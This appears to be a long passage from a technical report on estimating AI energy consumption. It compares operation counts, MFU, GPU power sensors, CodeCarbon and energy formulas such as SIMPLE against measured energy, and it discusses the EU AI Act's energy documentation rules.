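If a chip processes 8,192 tokens in one step in BF16, the forward pass performs about 8,192 FLOPs per byte of weights. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on a B200 at about 290 FLOPs per byte, so the time spent reading weights hardly matters. Most of the work is large matrix multiplications, and Liu and colleagues found that a fixed energy per FLOP works fairly well for these.

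The work also changes little from one step to the next. A training run typically repeats the same step for days or weeks, so the speed and power of the chips stay fairly constant. The energy per operation is then

energy per operation = average power per chip × PUE ÷ FLOP/s achieved per chip

where PUE is the multiplier for cooling and other data-centre overheads. If similar models reach similar speeds at similar power, a developer can measure this value in one run and use it to estimate others.

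This reasoning applies only when the network is large enough to keep the chips fully occupied, unlike the smaller networks in BUTTER-E. In very large runs, though, the chips must exchange results and may have to wait for one another. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues found in 2024 that training used chips less efficiently as the number of chips grew.

### Five language models from 2019 and 2020

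*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives the operation counts and energy use of five large training runs. Google trained the general text model T5, the chatbot Meena, the translation model GShard-600B and Switch Transformer on its own TPU v3 chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100s. GShard-600B and Switch Transformer are mixture-of-experts models, and the other three are dense.

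The chips are several generations old, so the energy per operation no longer applies to new models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Operations (10²² FLOPs) | Energy (MWh) | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Energy per parameter (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 | 4.05 | 85.7 | 7.6 | 28 |
| Meena | 2.6 | 11.2 | 232 | 7.5 | 321 |
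| GShard-600B | 619 | 1.33 | 24.1 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 8.22 | 179 | 7.8 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 31.4 | 1,287 | 14.8 | 26 |

Across Google's four models, the number of operations varies by a factor of 8.4, but the energy per operation varies by a factor of only 1.2. Multiplying each model's operations by the average of 7.4 picojoules per operation gives an estimate within 13% of its reported energy use. The two mixture-of-experts models have the lowest and the highest energy per operation, so the mixture-of-experts design had no consistent effect in these training runs, unlike in serving.

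Speed and power partly offset each other. Switch Transformer's chips ran 28% slower than GShard's but also drew 15% less power, so they used only 20% more energy per operation.

Parameter counts are a very poor guide to the energy used in training. Training Meena used about 2,300 times as much energy per parameter as training GShard. Ranking the five models by parameters puts six of the ten possible pairs in the wrong order for energy, while ranking them by operations puts none in the wrong order. Counting only active parameters helps, since GShard and Switch Transformer each use about 1.5 billion per token, but energy per active parameter still varies by a factor of 16.

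Much of the remaining variation comes from how much text each model processed in training, which its parameter count doesn't reflect. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, GPT-3's total corresponds to about 300 billion tokens and Meena's to about 7 trillion, counting repeated text each time the model saw it.

### What was measured and what was inferred

Google's power figures are measurements of the system, divided by the number of accelerators. They include memory, network connections, fans and the main processors. Google also measured the speed of the chips with a profiling tool, and it knew how many chips each run used and for how long. Patterson and colleagues then calculated

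operations = measured speed × chips × time

energy = measured power × chips × time × PUE

Both formulas include the number of chips and the time, so operations and energy would rise together even if the energy per operation varied more. The informative result is that the ratio of power to speed was nearly the same in all four runs. But four runs, all by one company on one type of chip, are a small sample.

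The operations counted are also those the chips performed, which can exceed the number implied by the model's design. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them for the backward pass. Since the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the total.

The GPT-3 figures rest on more assumptions. OpenAI published the total number of operations and told the researchers the speed and power of its V100s and the data centre's PUE. The researchers took the number of chips, 10,000, from an Nvidia press release and used it to calculate a training time of 14.8 days. The number of chips doesn't affect the energy estimate, because 1,000 chips would run for ten times as long. But the estimate was calculated from the operation count, using measured speed and power, so it can't independently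 confirm that operations predict energy.

The energy used per operation can differ widely between chips. Training GPT-3 used twice as much energy per operation as training the Google models, so applying their average to GPT-3 gives 640 MWh instead of 1,287 MWh. GPT-3's V100s reached 20% of their peak speed, compared with 28% to 39% for the Google models' TPUs.

By the manufacturers' ratings for peak speed and thermal design power (TDP), a V100 uses 2.4 picojoules per FLOP and a TPU v3 uses 3.7. The peak-speed formula therefore makes the V100 look 1.5 times as efficient, but in the measurements the TPU v3 was about twice as efficient. The formula's estimates are too low by a factor of about two for Google's models and six for GPT-3, though a small part of that gap comes from the equipment and cooling that the chip ratings exclude.

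### Errors within one type of chip and in the count itself

For some smaller runs in the same paper, operation counts are a poorer guide to energy use. Patterson and colleagues compared Transformer (Big), a translation model, with Evolved Transformer (Medium), which reaches the same accuracy with 36% fewer operations. Each run used eight chips.

| Chips, in the same Google data centre | Transformer (Big), energy (kWh) | Evolved Transformer (Medium), energy (kWh) | Energy saved |
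|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 221 | 185 | 16% |
| Google TPU v2 | 40 | 30 | 25% |

The operation count overstates the saving on both chips, by more than a factor of two on the P100, because the newer design used the hardware less efficiently. On the P100s, speed fell from 6.7 to 4.7 trillion FLOP/s, while power fell only from 296 to 271 watts per chip. Even in training, then, a developer would still need to measure whether a new architecture saves energy.

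Moving Transformer (Big) from the P100s to the TPUs cut its energy use by a factor of 5.5 without changing the number of operations. Running it on P100s in an average US data centre would have taken 316 kWh, eight times as much as on the TPUs.

People outside a company can also get the number of operations wrong. Google found the Evolved Transformer with an automated search that trained thousands of candidate networks. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's emissions by assuming that it tested full-size models. The search actually used a smaller model, which cut the computation in each training step by a factor of 2.3, and a batch one-eighth the size. These two differences made the estimate about 19 times too high. Differences in chips and data centres contributed another factor of nearly five, bringing it to 88 times Google's actual figure.

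The energy used by the final training run also doesn't include the experiments that came before it. Patterson and colleagues cite a case in which exploring designs took roughly as much computation as the final run, so an accurate count for that run would cover only about half of the project's computation.

### Model FLOP utilisation as a guide to power

Since the energy per operation depends on both speed and power, it would help to know whether one predicts the other. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* tests this in almost 3,000 short training runs. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the operations the model needs:

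MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs needed per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs about 9 billion FLOPs per token, ignoring attention. If an A100 trains it on 10,000 tokens per second, the training needs 90 trillion FLOP/s, or 29% of the chip's 16-bit peak. This percentage is the model FLOPs utilization (MFU). It excludes operations that recalculate earlier results, because they don't advance the training.

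MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays, which is the share of time the chip is running any program at all. A chip that spends all its time waiting for memory can show 100% GPU utilisation with an MFU near zero.

The study used six GPUs, five from Nvidia and one from AMD. On each, the researchers trained models from three families, with at most about 3 billion parameters, in up to three number formats. They varied the batch size from 1 to 128 and used passages of 512 or 2,048 tokens. They measured power with the GPUs' own sensors and, for each GPU, fitted it as a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to MFU.

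| GPU | Average error in power | MFU, batch of 1 | MFU, batch of 128 | Power, batch of 1 (W) | Power, batch of 128 (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 11.0% | 0.4% | 28.1% | 189 | 307 |
| Nvidia L40 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 200 | 315 |
| Nvidia L4 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 22.3% | 63 | 70 |
| Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 35.5% | 111 | 201 |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti | 12.5% | 0.3% | 14.9% | 97 | 169 |
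| AMD MI210 | 13.7% | 1.2% | 44.3% | 72 | 148 |

An average error of 4% to 14% is small enough for comparing possible set-ups before a run. However, the line must be refitted for every type of GPU, because one percentage point of MFU added 4.49 watts on the A100 but only 1.21 on the MI210. The L4's error is low because its power hardly changes, and MFU explained only 37% of that small variation.

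Fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size cut the average error to about 1%, but this probably overstates the method's accuracy. Each combination contains at most six configurations, from three models and two passage lengths. Passage length made no measurable difference, so each line is effectively fitted to three points. The researchers also calculated the error on the data they had used for the fit, so it does not show how well the method would predict the power of a new model.

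The method fails at a batch size of one, where the GPU spends much of its time waiting. MFU was at most 1.2%, but most of the GPUs still drew half to two-thirds as much power as they did with a batch of 128. According to the study, a single line can underestimate power by 70 to 120 watts on data-centre GPUs in this range. MFU would be even less useful for writing replies one token at a time, and the researchers suggest adding a measure of memory traffic.

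Predicting power is also easier than predicting energy. Energy per operation is power divided by the speed achieved. It was roughly 40 times higher with a batch of one than with a batch of 128 on the A100, and about 18 times higher on the MI210. Power changed by a factor of two at most, so nearly all of this difference came from MFU. A developer can't work out MFU from the number of operations alone, and so can't tell where in this range a run will fall. A simulator may be able to predict MFU, but any error in the predicted speed carries over to the energy.

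The tests were simpler than a real training run. Each used a single GPU, so there was no communication between chips, and the researchers switched off the faster attention programs that developers normally use. They also filled each batch with copies of one English prompt. Real text might give somewhat different results, because repeated values can lower a chip's power, as the experiments on matrix data showed.

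### The EU's rule on energy documentation

European law already allows companies to estimate energy use from computation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" as part of this documentation. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that providers can base the figure on the computational resources used if the energy consumption is unknown.

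The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. The main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concern high-risk systems, prohibited kinds of AI, the use of personal data to detect bias, and the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

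The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers providers a way to show that they comply. Its documentation form asks for the following:

- **Training energy:** a measured or estimated figure in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, with a description of the method. A provider may enter "N/A" if it can't make an estimate because a computing or hardware provider has not supplied critical information, but it must say what is missing.
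- **Training computation:** the number of operations, and the number of days of chip time for each type of chip.
- **Inference computation:** the number of operations needed for a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, with a description of the hardware. The form does not ask for inference energy.

Providers give these figures to the AI Office or national authorities only on request, and the recipients must keep them confidential.

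Allowing estimates for training is reasonable, but the phrase "computational resources" covers methods of very different quality. Starting from the same number of operations for GPT-3, the peak-speed formula gives about 210 MWh, the average energy per operation of Google's models gives 640 MWh, and the V100's measured speed and power give 1,287 MWh. Reporting any of these estimates to two significant figures would make it look far more precise than it is, although the description of the method should help the authorities spot a poor method.

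Estimating energy from chip time is safer than estimating it from operations. Multiplying the chip-days of the five runs by the chips' TDP, with no allowance for cooling, gives energy figures between 17% too low and 67% too high. These errors are much smaller than those of the peak-speed formula, which is off by a factor of two to six, because chip time already reflects how far below peak speed the hardware ran. Using average measured power and the data centre's PUE would reduce them further.

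This also weakens the case for the "N/A" option. A provider that can fill in the form's field for chip time can at least roughly estimate its energy use. Patterson and colleagues argued in 2021 that developers already know how many processors they used and for how long, and can use an average PUE if the data centre doesn't publish its own.

The rule for inference fits the evidence least well. The Code correctly explains that inference energy depends on more than the model, so the form asks only for an operation count, which depends on the model alone. But this count leaves out the other influences on energy, such as batch size. The form already asks for a test task and a description of the hardware, so it could also ask for the batch size and the energy used in that test.

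Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, formally complained that the "N/A" exemption violates the Act. According to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission had replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry in October 2026. Her office's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the outcome as encouragement rather than a finding that the Code must change.

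The Commission is also looking for better ways to measure energy use. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that it asked AI developers to contribute to a study that could lead to an energy label. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the Commission wants data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware. The Code's form already covers all three for training, but it has no field for the electricity used in inference.

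## Checking the meters and the estimation software

Most studies that compare counts with measured energy rely on the power sensor built into an Nvidia GPU. A large gap between a count and a sensor reading is evidence against the count only if the reading is much more accurate. Inaccurate readings can also mislead people trying to save energy. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) cites research in which optimising programs with inaccurate energy data could raise their energy use by 84%.

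### How Nvidia's sensor samples power

The three researchers tested over 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations with a program that switches a GPU between high and low power at precise intervals. On the cards they could physically access, they also fitted a meter between the power supply and the card that took 5,000 readings a second.

Nvidia's software updates its reading at fixed intervals, but each reading may cover only part of the interval. The table gives the results for the most immediate reading each GPU offers.

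| GPU | Time between readings (ms) | Time each reading covers (ms) | Share of time measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| RTX 3090 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| A100 and H100 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| GH200, GPU part | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Suppose an A100 repeats a task that draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 100 watts for 75 milliseconds. The true average is 175 watts. If the 25 milliseconds that the sensor measures in each cycle coincide with the busy part, every reading is 400 watts and the energy figure is 2.3 times too high. If they fall in the quiet part, the figure is 43% too low. The sensor starts its cycle when the computer boots, so the user can't control which part it measures. On a real A100, the same short program gave readings from 80 to 200 watts.

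By default, many newer GPUs also report their average power over the past second. If a GPU jumps from 50 to 300 watts for a fifth of a second, the reported average is only 100 watts when the work ends.

Both problems shrink in long runs of steady or quickly repeating work. A classifier that takes a few milliseconds per image runs several times within 25 milliseconds, so the unmeasured time is much like the measured time.

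Under a constant load, the error was about 5% of the power, or 35 watts for a GPU drawing 700 watts, whereas Nvidia's documentation had given a flat 5 watts. Yang and colleagues attribute the error mainly to small differences in the resistors that the sensors use to measure current. On any one card, the readings rose almost exactly in a straight line with the true power, so comparisons between programs on the same card are reliable. But if one card reads 5% high and another reads 5% low, equal consumption looks like a difference of 11%.

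The researchers then measured the energy of nine real programs, including ResNet-50 and BERT, on an RTX 3090 and an A100. When they ran each program once and took the readings at face value, the error averaged 39% and reached about 70%. They recommend four precautions:

- Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
- On GPUs with sampling gaps, add eight short pauses, evenly spaced, so that the sensor measures different parts of the work.
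- Repeat the whole measurement four times, with a random delay between trials.
- Discard the readings from the time when power is still rising, and shift the rest to line up with the work.

With these precautions, the average error fell to 5%, about what the resistors alone would cause. The team presented the work at the 2024 supercomputing conference, SC24. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) cites that version as finding that allowing for the gaps changes measured energy by 35% on average and by up to 65%. But these figures are for single short runs and would exaggerate the error in an experiment that lasts several minutes.

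### Energy counters and reading software

Some GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. Vellaisamy and colleagues used this counter for their H100 and H200 measurements because one-second averages are too coarse to measure short replies. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls the counter exact for such purposes, but found it on data-centre cards and not on the workstation and consumer cards that most university groups own.

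Calling the counter "exact" may be too strong. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* warns that the sampling gaps make naive use of the counter unreliable too. Yang and colleagues tested power readings rather than the counter, so their experiments don't show whether the gaps affect it. In *MelT* (2026), the counter agreed with sampled power to within 1.0%, but a fault in the board's sensor could affect both figures equally.

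An outside meter is a better check, and *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes one that takes 20,000 readings a second. During a two-second program on an RTX 4000 Ada, Nvidia's instantaneous reading followed the meter's reasonably well but missed short dips in power, while Nvidia's one-second average was useless for measuring the program's energy. The built-in readings of an AMD W7700 matched the meter closely.

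The software that collects the readings can also introduce errors. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 image classifiers on one of the GPUs. They read the GPU's power with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line program, which should have given ten readings a second. In 39% of the epochs (passes through the training data), it gave ten or fewer readings in about 12 seconds. The correlation with the meter was only 0.64 for single epochs, but 0.99 for complete training runs. When they bypassed nvidia-smi and called the underlying library directly, the correlation for single epochs rose to 0.99, so the errors came from nvidia-smi and not from the sensor.

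### CodeCarbon and the ML Emissions Calculator

The ML Emissions Calculator multiplies a processor's rated power by the running time the user enters. CodeCarbon reads the sensors of the GPU and the main processor while the program runs. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) checked both methods against a cheap energy meter plugged into the wall socket. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each run, and software read the digits.

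Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each on a workstation with an RTX 4090, and averaged three runs. Estimates based on rated power were up to 40% too high for the smallest models and up to 40% too low for the largest. CodeCarbon's estimates were 20% to 30% too low throughout.

The rated-power method assumes the same power for every model, in this case 300 watts. The GPU drew less than that with small models, while the whole workstation drew up to 534 watts with the largest. For medium-sized models, overestimating the GPU's power roughly offset leaving out the rest of the machine. The 300-watt figure, which Fischer took from the calculator, is wrong, since Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. Using the correct rating would reduce the shortfall for the model with the highest power draw from 44% to 16%, but it would increase the overestimates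 for small models.

CodeCarbon's shortfall is easier to explain, because its sensors don't cover losses in the power supply, fans or other devices in the machine. Fischer did not meter these parts separately, but they could plausibly account for the missing 20% to 30%. Such a steady error has little effect on comparisons between models. If CodeCarbon records 70% of one model's energy and 80% of another's, their ratio is off by only 14%.

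Fischer also reports much larger errors when the classifiers ran on the main processor without the GPU. For one classifier, CodeCarbon's error per 1,000 images rose from 12 joules to 5,225. But the processor needs far more time and energy for the same images, so the percentage error must have grown much less.

On the H100 server, Kocher and colleagues found that CodeCarbon also underestimated energy, but by 10.3% at most. The error may be smaller than on the workstation because two errors partly cancel out. When the server was idle, it drew 783 watts more than the sensors of its processors, memory and GPUs reported. CodeCarbon's formula assumes 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, or 750 watts for this server's 2,000 gigabytes. Memory probably uses far less than that, so the excess would make up for most of the missing power. On a server with less memory, the errors would not offset each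 other in this way. Calibrating the estimate on the server itself cut the maximum error to 8.9%, or to 6.6% if the researchers also estimated the load in advance.

### Energy outside the accelerator

Even an accurate GPU sensor leaves out the power used by the rest of the machine. Sometimes adding a fixed amount of power is enough to account for it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared GPU readings with external readings of the whole machine for an L40 and a Quadro RTX 5000. The relationship was linear (R² above 0.99), with a constant difference between the two readings.

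*Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) had much less success with language models split across several GPUs. Predictions of whole-system energy from GPU readings were off by 28.5% to 44.2% on average, depending on the model. Enskat and Wiesner trained on one GPU under a steady load, but GPUs that share a model must exchange results and wait for one another. The rest of the machine may therefore use more energy without a matching rise in the GPU readings.

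The name of a reading doesn't always show which components it covers. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a main processor, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading also covered the main processor and probably its memory, while the "average" reading covered only the GPU.

Google has published the most complete breakdown for a working service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues measured power at the machines' power supplies and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The table shows their result for the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025.

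| Component | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Main processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | 100% |

The total is 1.72 times the energy of the active accelerators. Elsworth and colleagues also imitated a typical laboratory test by counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, which gave 0.10 watt-hours. The full figure is 2.4 times as high. Counting more than the active accelerators contributes a factor of 1.7, and the lower efficiency of the average data centre contributes another 1.4.

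The factor of 1.72 is specific to Google's equipment. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, while Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58 for 2020. With a PUE of 1.58 and the same machines, the factor would be about 2.5. The breakdown also leaves out training, outside networks and users' own devices. The energy reported for the "median prompt" is a model's average, not a measurement of a single prompt. The researchers ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

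### Three measurement protocols

Published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B's energy use range from about 0.28 to 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues attribute this sixfold gap to different assumptions and measurement boundaries. Three widely used protocols show how much these can differ.

AI Energy Score gives models a star rating based on their GPU energy on an H100. It tests them with one request at a time so that no model benefits from a better choice of batch size. Elsworth and colleagues object that a real service would rarely run this way and that the low utilisation raises the energy per prompt. The reruns in Yang and Armour's *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* support the objection. With one request at a time, the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly, but its power fell only by a factor of 1.5. The penalty varied between models, so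 the rating may not rank them correctly for a busy service. One request at a time is realistic, however, for someone running a model alone on a desktop.

*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) aims to reproduce the conditions of a service. It runs a set of requests with different GPUs, batch limits and ways of splitting the model, then recommends the setting that uses the least energy while still replying fast enough. This is more useful to an operator, but it gives each model many energy figures, so anyone comparing two models must first choose a response time. The protocol measures only the GPUs, leaving out the host, idle machines and cooling. Google's accelerators used 40% more energy per prompt across all its data centres than in the best tenth, so a well-filled test server may seem more efficient than the service it represents.

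*MLPerf Power* (2024) aims to give the industry one standard method for measuring energy use. It meters complete systems, from devices that use microwatts to installations that use megawatts, so it doesn't rely on guesses about the parts that GPU sensors omit. Niu and colleagues object that it needs expensive instruments and treats language models like any other network, ignoring how operators split them across GPUs or manage their memory. The cost is a barrier for university groups, but cheaper methods that rely on built-in sensors have to estimate the energy use of the rest of the machine, and those estimates can be poor.

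### Meter errors against count errors

The table sets the errors of the meters beside some of the errors that researchers found in counts.

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| GPU sensor, steady load | about 5% either way |
| GPU sensor, one short run | 39% on average, up to about 70% |
| CodeCarbon against a wall meter | 20% to 30% too low |
| Accelerators alone against Google's full total | too low by a factor of 1.7 |
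| Peak-speed formula, 1,200 image classifiers | too low by a factor of 3 on average and 40 at worst |
| Token count, two Gemma models | equal counts, 23-fold difference in energy |
| Fixed energy per MAC, small convolutional network | too low by a factor of 126 |

The large errors in estimates based on counts are far too big for a faulty meter to have caused, and correcting the meters would increase some of them. CodeCarbon supplied the reading behind the 126-fold error, and if that reading was also too low, the true error was larger. The peak-speed formula's true error would also be larger, because GPU readings leave out the rest of the server.

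Sensor error is also fairly unlikely to distort correlations and savings measured on a single card. A sensor that reads 5% high for every model doesn't change a correlation, so it can't explain why the correlation between FLOPs and energy was only 0.87 across the 1,200 classifiers. It couldn't produce the fourfold saving from TensorRT either.

Measurements of small effects and short events are less reliable. For example, Wang and colleagues found that a much longer prompt hardly changed total energy on an A100, but the GPU processed the prompt in about a tenth of a second, and the sensor measures only a quarter of such an interval. Comparisons between machines also depend on which components are counted. The GB10 desktop computer lost its apparent advantage over the RTX PRO 6000 once Yang and Armour counted its whole chip package.

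## Formulas that add memory, time and calibration

To estimate the energy use of networks they can't measure directly, several research groups use formulas with added terms for what an operation count leaves out. They fit the constants to measurements of other networks, so the best test of a formula is its error on models or settings left out of the fit.

### Convolutions with equal operation counts

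*Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla, 2021) reports layer timings on an Nvidia Quadro T2000, a laptop GPU. The table shows four convolutions with 1 by 1 filters, each taking 327.68 million FLOPs. The first processes only one position, so it is equivalent to a fully connected layer.

| Image size | Channels in and out | Weights (millions) | Measured time (ms) | Time from corrected count (ms) |
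|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 12,800 and 12,800 | 163.8 | 6.39 | 6.15 |
| 1 × 2 | 6,400 and 12,800 | 81.9 | 3.22 | 3.35 |
| 2 × 2 | 6,400 and 6,400 | 41.0 | 1.63 | 1.85 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,200 and 3,200 | 10.2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The last layer is 14 times as fast as the first. Asperti and colleagues attribute this to parallelism, since a GPU can easily work on many positions of an image at once. A simpler explanation also fits their figures. The GPU probably spent most of its time fetching weights, and a layer with more positions uses each fetched weight more often. The time is almost proportional to the number of weights, at about 0.04 milliseconds per million. At four bytes per weight, the GPU would be reading roughly 100 gigabytes per second, which is plausible for a laptop GPU.

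The correction, which they call α-FLOPs, multiplies the usual count by a factor that shrinks as the image grows:

α-FLOPs = FLOPs × ((s + β × (S − s)) ÷ S)^γ

Here S is the number of positions (width times height). The constant s is 1 for 1 by 1 filters and rises slowly with filter size. Asperti and colleagues fitted β and γ to running times on the T2000 and got 0.02 and 0.99 for 1 by 1 filters, and 0.001 and 0.56 for larger ones. With β at 0.02, each position after the first counts about 2% as much as the first. The 4 by 4 layer has 16 positions, so the factor is about 0.083 and the corrected count is 27 million.

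The predicted time is within 4% of the measurement for the first two layers, but 14% too high for the third and 35% too high for the fourth. The paper plots predictions for many other layers but doesn't give an overall error for layers left out of the fit. It leaves depthwise convolutions, for which operation counts are the poorest guide to running time, to future work.

The larger limitation is that α-FLOPs predict running time rather than energy. Asperti and colleagues did not measure energy but assumed that it follows running time. *Beyond FLOPs* nevertheless cites their paper as showing that FLOPs correlate poorly with energy.

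### Adding memory traffic

For language models, Vartziotis and colleagues add a term for memory to the one for arithmetic:

energy = a × (prefill FLOPs + decode FLOPs) + b × bits moved × η

The constants a and b are 0.52 picojoules per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit, both from earlier measurements of the H100. The bits moved are the weights read, new entries written to the KV cache and old entries reread from it. The factor η allows for inefficient use of memory and grows with model size. Two more factors adjust the amounts of weight and cache data. The researchers tuned all three factors to energy measurements that Caravaca and colleagues published in 2025.

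They then compared the formula with results from the same study, for a prompt and a reply of 500 tokens each. The errors were 27%, 23%, 5% and 27% for models with 8, 24, 70 and 72 billion parameters. Because that study also supplied the calibration data, these errors are weak evidence of how accurate the formula would be for a new model. The calculation is also hard to reproduce. The published constants give about 68 joules for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the paper reports 42 and the measured value was 33.

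Two of the formula's assumptions look wrong, in opposite directions. It uses six FLOPs per parameter per token, which is the count for training. Inference needs two, so the arithmetic term is about three times too large. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the memory term covers reading only about 4% of the weights per request. But generating 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the weights, so even if 500 requests shared every pass, each request's share would be one complete read. Such errors can partly cancel, so a reasonable total doesn't show that the split between arithmetic and memory is right.

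### One model or many

A formula can be very accurate when fitted to each model separately. *SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) estimates a request's energy from six terms: a fixed amount, the prompt length, the reply length, the squares of both lengths, and their product. The product accounts for the model rereading the cache for the whole prompt each time it generates a token, and the square of the reply length accounts for it also rereading the cache for the reply so far. With constants fitted to each model on an H100, the average error was 1.79%.

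A linear formula, which assigns a fixed energy to each prompt token and each reply token, had an average error of 38% on the same measurements, even when fitted to each model. One reason is that the energy per reply token varied by a factor of about 33 between the most and least efficient combinations of prompt and reply lengths.

SweetSpot's constants include all the effects of a model's design, so they can't be used for another model. The SIMPLE law, from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, uses the same measurements but includes the design explicitly. In the table, p is the number of prompt tokens, r is the number of reply tokens, and L is the number of layers. The model's width, d, is the number of values that represent one token inside it. R is the number of sets of keys and values divided by the number of attention heads. It equals 1 for multi-head attention and is smaller for grouped-query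 attention.

| Part of the energy | Formula | Fitted constants (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the prompt | k₁ × d² × L × p | k₁ = 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Rereading the KV cache | k₂ × d × L × R × (p × r + r² ÷ 2) | k₂ = 1.041 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Other work for each new token | (k₃ × d × L − k₀) × r | k₃ = 2.020 × 10⁻⁷, k₀ = 1.866 × 10⁻³ |

The three parts add up to the GPU energy for one request. The constants come from 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each running on one H100 with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software. Prompts and replies ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens.

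The researchers tested the law by fitting it to 12 of the models and predicting the thirteenth, repeating this for every model. They tested several other formulas the same way.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Average error on the model left out |
|---|---|---|
| SweetSpot, one set of constants for all models | 6 | 69% |
| Model size and token counts | 5 | 45% |
| FLOPs and memory operations | 3 | 40% |
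| Vartziotis and colleagues, refitted | 6 | 38% |
| Separate constant for each step of the calculation | 25 | 14% |
| SIMPLE | 4 | 13% |

Adding a count of memory operations to a count of FLOPs therefore did not produce an accurate formula. The fit assigned 4.3 picojoules to each memory operation, which the paper calls consistent with hardware measurements. But each operation moves a 16-bit value, which takes 187 picojoules at Vartziotis and colleagues' figure of 11.68 picojoules per bit. This gap suggests why the formula was inaccurate. The count included separate reads of the weights for every request, although up to 1,024 requests shared them, so the fit had to assign far too little energy to each read.

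The 13% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose SIMPLE's terms by testing which ones mattered, apparently on the same 13 models. Two of the models, OPT 2.7B and Granite 3B, also have identical values of d, L and R, so leaving out one of them is a weak test.

### Applying the SIMPLE law to a request

Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, 32 layers and an R of 1/4. For a prompt of 500 tokens and a reply of 500, the law gives

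prompt: 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4,096² × 32 × 500 = 8.9 joules

cache: 1.041 × 10⁻⁹ × 4,096 × 32 × ¼ × 375,000 = 12.8 joules

other work: (2.020 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,096 × 32 − 0.001866) × 500 = 12.3 joules

The total is 34.0 joules. Caravaca and colleagues measured 33.4 joules for a model of this size with the same token counts. They may have used different software and batch sizes, so the close agreement is partly luck. An operation count gives only 8.3 joules, based on two FLOPs per parameter, about 16 trillion FLOPs for the request, and 0.52 picojoules per FLOP.

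The next table changes the request's length while keeping the model the same.

| Prompt and reply (tokens) | FLOPs (trillions) | Prompt (J) | Cache (J) | Other work (J) | Total (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 16 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 24 | 17.8 | 21.3 | 12.3 | 51.4 |
| 500 and 1,000 | 24 | 8.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 | 67.6 |

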